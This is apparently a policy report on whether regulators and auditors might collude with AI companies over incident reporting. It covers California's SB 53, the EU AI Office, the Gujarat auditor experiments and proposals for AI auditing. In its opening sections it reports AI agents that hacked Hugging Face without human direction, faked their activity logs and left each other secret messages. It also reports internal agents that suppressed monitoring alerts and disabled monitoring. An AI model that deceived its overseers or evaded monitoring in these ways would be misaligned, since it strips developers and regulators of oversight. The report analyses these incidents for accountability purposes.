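The Assembly's privacy committee and its select committee on cybersecurity held a joint hearing on 10 August, which CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) transcribes. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Readers can check his claim against the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident.

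| Kind of incident | Facts of the Hugging Face breach | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, with death or injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack that no human directed, but no deaths and no known damage near $1 billion | Almost certainly not |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
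| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked parts of their logs and left each other secret messages | Arguable |

An incident counts as deception only if the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Faking activity logs looks like an example of such a technique. The agents were in an evaluation, but it was designed to test their hacking, which is not obviously a test of whether a model will deceive its developer. OpenAI could reply that a test which rewards agents for getting round technical obstacles also encourages them to get round its monitoring.

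The third condition, that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to judge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions no human had directed. That comes close to conceding that the condition is met. But the statute sets a very high bar for catastrophic risk, and a break-in at Hugging Face is far from harm on that scale.

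Snow's answer was therefore sound for three of the four kinds of incident and debatable for deception. Fischer and Presta similarly conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met California's standard, or the nearly identical one that will apply in New York and Illinois. An honest office and a colluding one would give the same answer about an event outside the definition, so the testimony is very weak evidence of collusion.

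The Office's later conduct is a little more informative. Snow testified 16 days before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. By 9 September the findings were public, and a spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't address deception. If the Office's files contain a written analysis of the deception clause, updated after 26 August, that would support the explanation that the law is narrow. A note from a staff member who thought the clause applied, followed by an unexplained decision to drop the matter, would count against it.

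The other innocent explanations have less support. A lack of skill may have contributed, since few people at a disaster agency can be expected to judge whether deceptive agents raise the risk of catastrophe. An openly chosen cooperative policy doesn't fit well, because the Office claimed that no report was due, not that it was forgiving a late one. OpenAI may have concealed what it knew in May, but it had disclosed the breach itself almost three weeks before the hearing.

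### Who made the law so narrow?

Industry influence is easier to see in the history of the statute than in its enforcement. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, after technology executives and eight California members of Congress objected. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, which would have required yearly outside audits. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He has a stake in saying so, because he was running for Congress on AI safety. His campaign had received hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

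If lobbying produced the narrow definition, that might be capture of the law, but it would not show that the officials who later applied the definition colluded. Some of the same people have since changed their position. On 21 August, OpenAI called for stronger rules, a reversal described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose ways of extending reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations he announced in November included expanding incident reporting. A government that wanted to keep these incidents quiet would have had little reason to ask for broader reporting.

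Legislators also doubted whether companies were following the existing law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had already accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its safety framework required, as Fortune (2026) reported. SB 53 requires large operators to follow their frameworks. The accusation was about safeguards, not a missing incident report, and no regulator or court is known to have endorsed it.

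### The attorney general's case

The Office of Emergency Services saw nothing to report, but the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced a formal investigation by early September. Around 1 October, he served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

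Attorney General Bonta can seek penalties under SB 53, but press accounts describe a case built on other laws. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly through deceptive promises about safety. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. His choice of older, general laws would make sense if SB 53 did not clearly apply.

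OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations.

The suit is good evidence against a state-wide understanding to protect OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence about the Office of Emergency Services, because OpenAI had announced the breach and Bonta did not need the Office to tell him about it. If the operator and the Office had both kept quiet about some other incident, he might never have heard of it.

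Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Someone with access to both the list of those incidents and the Office's file could compare them to help test the Office's work. Most of the 80 probably fall outside the narrow definition, and if the list came from OpenAI's own disclosures, it is not an independent measure. But even a few incidents that met the definition and were missing from the file would be worth explaining.

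According to the complaint, OpenAI also reported in early October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because the agents were deployed rather than being tested, the exception for evaluations would probably not apply. Whether the incident was reportable would depend on whether the agents used deception and whether the incident showed increased catastrophic risk. This case is a better candidate for a critical safety incident than the breach that received most of the attention. If OpenAI filed a report with the Office, outsiders can't see how the Office classified it.

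### Did the EU open formal proceedings?

The European Commission's AI Office has received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic and has sent binding requests for information. It does not appear to have opened formal proceedings by early December, although several press accounts say it is investigating both companies.

The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first requests for information later that month. Mondaq describes two sets. One went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The figure of 30 in some coverage of the incidents therefore overstates how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Ignoring a request or giving misleading answers can bring the same maximum fine as failing to report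 an incident, but the Office uses these requests as a preliminary tool before any formal proceedings.

Most reports of an investigation rely on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October. According to a summary of that report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent its requests. Constantin adds that The Next Web had not independently verified the Euronews report. Fischer and Presta also cite Euronews when they write that the Office opened an investigation.

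Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave a different account on 9 November. She told Portuguese journalists that the first step is always a request for information and that "it is also possible" to start investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026, in Portuguese). Press references to an "investigation" therefore probably mean the requests. Later in November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as gathering information.

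Virkkunen also said that the Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. The Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. She said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She attributed this to companies not always knowing what their own agents were doing.

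This is an admission that the reporting system had missed some incidents, at least at first. It doesn't identify who was responsible, but a regulator that had agreed to overlook incidents would be unlikely to complain publicly that it had too little information. The questions came 15 weeks after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. That seems slow, but a new office with many companies to question could easily take that long without wanting to protect one of them.

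The EU rules may also not cover these incidents. The Hugging Face breach caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, and arguably no serious harm to property, so it may not count as a "serious incident". Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. According to Constantin, some lawyers also argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers testing. A Commission official disagreed, saying the act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

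If the lawyers are right, OpenAI told the Commission about Hugging Face without being required to. That would be to its credit, but the lack of a reporting duty would leave the Office with a weak legal basis for punishing anyone. If the Office ends its inquiries without a fine, observers would need to know which legal view it adopted before they could call the result lenient.

Companies may also be gaining influence over what counts as reportable. After the wiki incident, OpenAI decided to develop its own standards for when and how to report such events, and it hopes others in the industry will find them useful, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026). Regulators with little technical experience might reasonably borrow a good standard, but they would then be judging a company by rules it wrote itself. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners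 and researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what companies declare, and to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

### National AI leadership as a shared interest

The US government openly wants the country to lead in AI, which could give it a reason to play down incidents. Jefferson Public Radio reports that President Trump favours faster AI development because of competition with China and has called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". In 2025, he signed an executive order to block state laws on AI safety, and in September 2026 he and six executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

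California has a financial stake in its AI companies. They attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. In budget projections, the money helps turn a multi-billion-dollar deficit into a surplus. A scandal at either company might cost the state money, so state officials could have a reason to avoid one even without the offer of a job.

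Yet governments with these interests have acted against the companies, so if a shared interest in American leadership has restrained enforcement, it has not done so everywhere. California sued one of the two firms that had done most for its budget. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, is investigating the industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters described this as the first formal US enforcement investigation to focus on the dangers of autonomous agents, according to Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă*. Iowa's attorney general, a Republican, is leading a group of 15 states seeking explanations from OpenAI.

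The federal evidence is still mixed. How the Federal Trade Commission closes its investigation will be more informative than the fact that it opened one, because investigations can end quietly. The agency is also not enforcing a duty to report incidents, because no federal law clearly imposes one. The main federal law against hacking is of little help too, since it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and when an agent acts by itself there is no obvious person to charge. Fewer federal cases than expected could therefore result from gaps in the law as easily as from a wish to protect national champions.

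The EU is a useful comparison because it has no frontier AI companies of its own to protect. However, its regulators have had to rely on foreign companies volunteering access to their most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. OpenAI offered access to one model, and a Commission spokesman publicly praised the company's transparency, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about another model had produced no agreement. A regulator that relies on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that offers it. There is no sign that this incentive softened the Commission's treatment of OpenAI, which received the same further questions as Anthropic in November.

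All of these responses concern incidents that the public already knew about. By September, politicians had much to gain from looking tough on AI, and ignoring a famous breach would have hurt any regulator. If regulators and companies shared an interest in silence, it would have more effect on incidents that no journalist had heard of, and the events of 2026 provide almost no evidence about those.

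### What two studies of industry influence measured

Two studies have looked for capture in AI policy more directly, but neither was designed to detect collusion in enforcement. For a 2024 study, Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts what outcomes would amount to capture in the United States, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape what policymakers pay attention to. They worried mainly that capture would lead to missing or weak regulation, or to regulation that favoured some policy goals too heavily over others.

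This worry is mostly about the content of the rules, so it has little bearing on how officials handled the incidents of 2026. The experts said little about enforcement, and no American state then had a frontier AI reporting law in force. Seventeen people are also too few to measure expert opinion precisely. If 12 of 17 randomly chosen experts held a view, the share among all experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 90 percent, and people chosen for their knowledge of a subject are not a random sample.

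Birhane and colleagues (2026) used news coverage instead. They read 100 articles, labelled each passage describing a way in which industry may have captured policy, and found 249 instances. The method is good for showing what forms influence takes, and a regulator could use such a catalogue as a list of things to look for.

The count of 249 instances can't show how common capture is. An article about a lobbyist who failed, or an official who enforced the rules as usual, is less likely to be written or to enter the sample. Without a count of such cases, researchers can't calculate a rate. The total also depends on how many articles the researchers read and how finely they divided each story. At about 2.5 instances per article, another 100 similar articles would have roughly doubled it. To measure how often influence weakens enforcement, researchers would have to start from a complete set of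 decisions, such as those the Office of Emergency Services made on every incident report it reviewed in a year, and find out how many of those decisions operators had managed to change.

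## Which changes to inspectors' and auditors' incentives reduce collusion?

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers and the pollution regulator changed who chose, paid and checked the private auditors of industrial plants. False reports fell by about 80 percent. Plants there had colluded with the auditors to deceive the regulator, so the result is more relevant to audits of AI companies than to officials, who are not usually paid by the companies they oversee.

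### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to send the state's Pollution Control Board a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the plant's air and water. Originally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Taking a full set of samples at a typical textile plant cost roughly four times as much, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

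Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to file these audits. They left 240 plants under the old system and made four changes for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
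- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

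Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the back-checks found levels above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Plants that clean up just enough to comply could produce the same pattern, but only 19 percent of the back-checks fell in that range.

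Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement doesn't simply reflect more honest auditors joining the trial. Some false reporting continued, since auditors' particle readings still bunched below the limit more than the back-check readings did.

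About six months after the last audits, the researchers had the plants' pollution measured independently. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 when the highest 1 percent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The worst polluters made most of the reductions, and the Board was also most likely to take severe action against them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where the Board was likely to act on them.

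### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes because every plant in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test each one alone. Duflo and colleagues also argued that the changes depend on each other. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still picks her, she has a reason to be lenient so that it picks her again. If the regulator assigns her but nobody checks her work, she can take a secret payment from the plant.

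Weaker evidence suggests that checks and accuracy pay both helped. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system soon after a back-check there, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

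Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees statewide in January 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the experiment's researchers belong. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the Board had still not introduced on-site back-checks four years later. Officials read the audit reports instead. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, suggests that the reason could be a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. The 80 percent figure may therefore not hold for the system Gujarat runs.

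Even the full package might weaken with time. Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers could eventually start colluding with auditors, which a two-year trial would probably miss. They tentatively estimated that the reform had a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, but the benefit estimate relies on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

### The cost of removing discretion

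The same researchers also tested choosing inspections at random, in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). They more than doubled the number of inspections at 481 of 960 Gujarati plants and required officials to allocate the extra visits at random, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*.

The extra random visits improved compliance only slightly, and they found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves. When officials chose, they inspected half of the plants less than once a year but could make ten visits to those they expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation based on the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits had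 little effect.

Officials who decide which sites to inspect can avoid the ones they are colluding with, so discretion still leaves room for collusion. A regulator could limit this, and keep most of the benefit of discretion, by choosing a small share of inspections at random. Suppose it makes 100 inspections, and each inspection chosen by officials prevents three units of pollution while each random one prevents one. Making ten of them random lowers the total from 300 units to 280, a loss of about 7 percent. The real loss would probably be smaller, because officials would give up their least promising visits first.

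For AI incidents, officials could decide which reports to pursue while someone else reviewed a random sample of the ones they had closed. An official who closed a report as a favour could then not be sure it would stay closed. Discretion may also be less valuable at a new AI regulator than it was at Gujarat's regulator, since a new regulator has little experience of which operators are likely to cause trouble.

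### Rotation and lost expertise

Covert favours depend on two sides dealing with each other repeatedly, so moving officials between companies should make favours riskier. *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004) reports an experiment in which participants played officials and companies that could bribe them. Bribes were lower and officials made fewer harmful decisions when participants changed partners every round than when pairs stayed together. The results for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment with the same game, so differences between the two sets of participants might explain part of the gap.

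Later experiments suggest how rotation works. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials who took a bribe from a stranger were less likely to do what the briber wanted. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), where officials had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe, rotation did not reduce the share of companies that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer.

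An AI specialist rotated between operators would probably have a reputation, unlike a stranger in a laboratory experiment. There are only a few large operators, and each might know how officials had treated the others. Rotation also does little to reduce officials' hope of an industry job, because either operator can still hire an official who moves from one's files to the other's.

Rotating auditors doesn't help much either if the company chooses the replacement. Before the Gujarat experiment, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, but the false readings continued. When one firm's time was up, the plant could hire another lenient one.

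The main drawback of rotation is lost expertise. The FAA refused to rotate its supervising inspectors after the Southwest case because of the expense. Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments of more than a year where an auditor first has to learn a client's books. If an AI specialist needs three months to understand an operator's systems, she would spend a quarter of her time learning under yearly rotation, and about 8 percent under rotation every three years. A regulator could also leave its specialists in place and rotate only the official who decides whether to close a case. That official would rely on the specialists' technical account, so this would not help if the specialists were colluding.

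### Waiting periods and higher pay

A cooling-off period bars officials, for some time after they leave, from joining or representing the companies they oversaw. This makes a future job less valuable as a reward for leniency. In the earlier example, an official who expected to gain $1 million from an industry job, and to lose $2 million if exposed, would be deterred only if the chance of exposure was at least 50 percent. If the $1 million would have come evenly over five years, and she earns only her government salary during a two-year wait, her gain falls to $600,000 and a 30 percent chance is enough to deter her.

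But the same wait may deter good recruits. An engineer who could earn $300,000 a year more in industry would lose $600,000 by accepting a two-year ban. The loss is greatest for the people companies most want to hire, so a ban is most likely to deter those who are best at reading a model's logs. A ban could also remove a reason to be strict, since the hope of private work may have made some SEC lawyers tougher.

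If a ban on jobs after leaving the agency covers only the operators whose cases an inspector handled, she would still have other places to work, such as evaluation companies. The agency could also pay her during the wait, which would cost $400,000 per departing inspector for a two-year ban at $200,000 a year. A ban only on representing clients would be less of a burden on recruits, but it would still allow behind-the-scenes advice.

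Higher salaries would help with recruitment, but the evidence that they reduce corruption by themselves is weak. A study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. In Gujarat, some auditors earned the higher fee at certain plants but kept filing less truthful reports at others, so extra income alone had evidently not made them honest.

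### When does a second auditor deter collusion?

A back-check assumes that the second auditor is more trustworthy than the first. Kofman and Lawarrée studied this assumption in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993). In their model, a company's owner can use an internal auditor, who is cheap but may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who is honest but expensive. The owner can rely on the internal auditor and send the external one at random, often enough to deter collusion. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of the external audit and the size of the penalties.

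A simplified version shows how the two are related. Suppose an operator saves G if its auditor hides an incident, and a second auditor checks the work with probability q and always finds the truth. If the pair are caught, the operator loses the saving and the two of them pay penalties of F in total. Collusion doesn't pay when

q ≥ G / (G + F)

If G is $5 million and F is $20 million, the second auditor must check 20 percent of audits, the same share as in Gujarat. Penalties can include the loss of an auditor's licence and all her future work, so F may be much larger than any fine.

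AI audits would differ from pollution audits in two ways. First, there are fewer companies to audit. If ten operators each had one audit a year and a second auditor repeated two of those audits, chosen at random, an auditor who falsified the same operator's audit every year would have a 33 percent chance of going five years without being checked. Second, two honest auditors might disagree about whether a model's deception was serious, while two readings of the same pollutant should roughly match. It would be safer for the second auditor to check facts, such as whether the first auditor opened the logs she claimed to have read or missed an entry in the operator's internal incident register.

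### Why hide the auditor's pay from the company?

To bribe an auditor, a company has to guess what she would accept. If it knows she earns a $60,000 bonus for reporting a problem, it can offer slightly more. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, studied what happens if the authority varies the reward at random and tells only the auditor how large it is.

Suppose an auditor gets a bonus for reporting an incident, and her silence is worth $100,000 to the company. If the company knows the bonus is $60,000, an offer just above that always succeeds and leaves the company nearly $40,000 better off. Now suppose half of the auditors have a bonus of $30,000 and half have one of $90,000, so the average is unchanged, but the company can't tell who has which. An offer just above $90,000 would always succeed but gain the company less than $10,000. An offer just above $30,000 would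 gain almost $70,000 but succeed only half the time, for an average gain of about $35,000. The company therefore makes the lower offer, and half of its bribes fail. An auditor with a high bonus can't easily convince the company that she has one, because every auditor would say the same to get a larger bribe.

Random pay can also increase bribery. A known bonus of $100,000 would stop all bribery in this example, but if half of the auditors had bonuses of $50,000 and half had $150,000, the company could afford to bribe those with the smaller bonus. Ortner and Chassang showed that whether random incentives are best depends on what the company and the auditor already don't know about each other. If a company can't tell scrupulous auditors from unscrupulous ones, it already faces some uncertainty, and adding more may not help.

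The idea would be hard to use for AI incidents. It deals with offers of money, but an operator is more likely to offer future work, whose value doesn't depend on guessing a bonus. A bonus for finding incidents could also tempt an auditor to exaggerate. Paying auditors for accuracy, measured by back-checks as in Gujarat, avoids that problem because it penalises both overstatement and understatement.

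### Who would choose, pay and dismiss an AI auditor?

Most plans for auditing AI companies resemble Gujarat's old system more than its new one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations", which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. California's SB 813 offered developers protection from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five approved organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Developers would typically choose and pay the verifier under such schemes, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

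AI Frontiers reports that SB 813 failed in the 2026 session, but Gizmodo reported in September that it had been signed. The 2025 draft of another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed people to report misconduct by auditors. A register could help a state exclude a dishonest auditor from working for all of its clients at once, but it would not stop an operator from choosing the most lenient auditor on the list.

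In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

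| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who can end the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Not the plant |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Probably the operator | Probably the operator | Probably the operator |
| SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act | Operator, from an approved list | Operator | Probably the operator, by switching; the state, by withdrawing approval |
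| Embedded evaluators | Probably the company | Not settled in the pledges | Probably the company |
| White House accord | Probably the company | Probably the company | Probably the company |

The aviation regulator delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and public companies hire and pay the firms that audit them. This makes both awkward examples for an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), which defends the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether an aircraft is ready to fly and that public companies don't approve their own accounts. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* similarly argues that the industry can't be trusted to "grade its own homework", but under the model Fathom promotes, a company would still normally choose its own verifier.

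Dependence on clients may be worse in AI than in pollution auditing. Many AI assessors are small and could easily come to rely on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*. An assessor with three clients would lose perhaps a third of its income if one left, so it has a reason to avoid offending them even if nobody mentions the contract.

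Embedded evaluators might see far more than a yearly auditor, but they would work alongside the people they were judging. Bazerman and others, cited by Duflo and colleagues, suggested that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, though, auditors became more truthful when their incentives changed. A company that can narrow an evaluator's access or end it after a bad report would recreate the incentives those auditors had before the change. OpenAI had already agreed on the scope of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and that scope left out OpenAI's own conduct.

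Illinois is probably the easiest place to try something closer to the Gujarat package. The state could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a compulsory charge on operators and have someone else repeat a random share of the work. It would also have to extend the audits to incident reporting, which the current audit duty doesn't cover. Auditors could then randomly sample an operator's internal incident records and check whether the operator had reported the incidents that qualified.

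### The case for licensed private regulators

Some proposals go beyond audits and hand much of the regulator's work to private organisations. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the results they want, such as a low accident rate for automated vehicles, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators. Clark works at Anthropic, a company that such a system could cover.

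Hadfield and Clark argue that governments struggle to turn broad goals into technical rules for AI, while industry bodies that write their own rules aren't accountable to voters. Under their plan, elected governments would still choose the goals, and private regulators would compete to find better ways of meeting them. A private regulator might build software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and checks its AI systems. It could also work in several countries, with a licence from each.

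Competition could also reward leniency, as it did among Gujarat's auditors. The plan's main protection is that governments would audit the private regulators and judge them by results. That may work for common events such as fraudulent transactions, but serious AI incidents are so rare that a year without any would reveal little about a private regulator or an operator.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled how a government should pay private regulators. In the model, a regulator chooses whether to invest in good evaluation, and AI companies see its choice before deciding whether to take risks. If the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught, a regulator whose good evaluation deters companies from taking risks earns nothing, so it has no reason to keep investing.

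Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Suppose good evaluation costs a regulator $1 million and the government pays $2 million. A regulator that invests in good evaluation keeps $1 million, while one that doesn't keeps the full $2 million unless the government discovers its failure, in which case it gets nothing. Good evaluation is therefore more profitable only if the government discovers more than half of these failures, and to do that it would need its own information about what companies were doing.

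The basic model leaves out the two problems that caused most of the damage in Gujarat. Companies are paired with regulators, so they can't shop for a lenient one, and neither side can pay the other for silence. In the model, a regulator who invests in good evaluation also uses it honestly, whereas a colluding regulator might find the evidence and hide it. The results are useful for deciding how to reward effort, but they don't establish that private regulators would resist capture.

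### Would insurers be better judges?

An AI Frontiers essay, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An operator would still pay for the assessment of its risks, but an insurer that assessed them too leniently would lose its own money when something went wrong. This is an advantage over an auditor, who usually collects the same fee whether or not her client later causes harm.

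The strength of an insurer's incentive to prevent collusion depends on how much of the loss it bears. If a policy pays at most $500 million and an incident does $10 billion of damage, the insurer covers only 5 percent. It would have little reason to care whether a disaster cost $1 billion or $10 billion, though California's definition of catastrophic risk begins at around $1 billion. Insurers may not want the business. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers writing AI exclusions into their policies and lacking data on the frequency and size of losses. It recommends a federal incident database and public support for losses too large for private insurers.

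A post from the Institute for Law & AI also raises the possibility that insurers might protect their clients from lawsuits without making them safer, and that outside verification might become a box-ticking exercise. Its author works for a company that insures AI, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate these doubts.

An insurer gains when its client prevents an incident, but once one has happened, a public report may lead injured people to make claims. The operator and the insurer would then both save money by keeping the incident quiet. A law that made insurance compulsory would need to require insurers to disclose any reportable incident they learned of, with penalties large enough to outweigh the claims they hoped to avoid.

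## Do whistleblowers, second regulators and public reports make collusion harder?

An operator can hide an incident most easily when only one outsider knows about it. If several people hold the evidence and some would gain by revealing it, a regulator who stays silent takes a bigger risk, and that silence is worth less to the operator. Legislators can create these conditions by protecting employees who speak up, requiring that reports go to several authorities, opening the regulator's files to outside groups, or publishing part of them. The theory behind these designs is reasonably good, but hardly anyone has measured their effect on collusion.

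### Whistleblowers in California and the EU

In California, operators file incident reports with the Office of Emergency Services, but *SB 53* protects employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If the Office had agreed to overlook an incident, an employee's disclosure would reach someone outside that agreement.

A whistleblower's protection under California's SB 53 depends on what she discloses. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects any employee who reports a violation of it, such as an operator's failure to file a reportable incident. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule. It is unclear who belongs to this group. An engineer outside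 it who reported something like the Hugging Face breach, which California considered not reportable, might have to argue that she had good reason to think the law covered it. The protections also apply only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law.

Large operators must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and remind covered employees of their rights in writing every year, according to the Labor Code text on FindLaw. An employee who makes a report receives monthly updates, and officers and directors receive a summary every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The operator doesn't have to send the summary to an officer whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. These summaries could help an investigator, because they are dated evidence of what the company's leaders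 knew. But a report through this channel warns the operator that someone is unhappy and gives it time to prepare.

An employee who suffers retaliation can also sue on her own. Her lawsuit might bring internal documents about the incident into court even if no official wanted to see them.

The European Commission's AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in late November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI providers can use it anonymously (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can also answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are, which makes their reports much easier to investigate. However, EU law protects them against retaliation for reports about the AI Act only from 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. An OpenAI employee who had used the tool in June to report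 the agents on the German wiki would have had only anonymity to protect them from retaliation.

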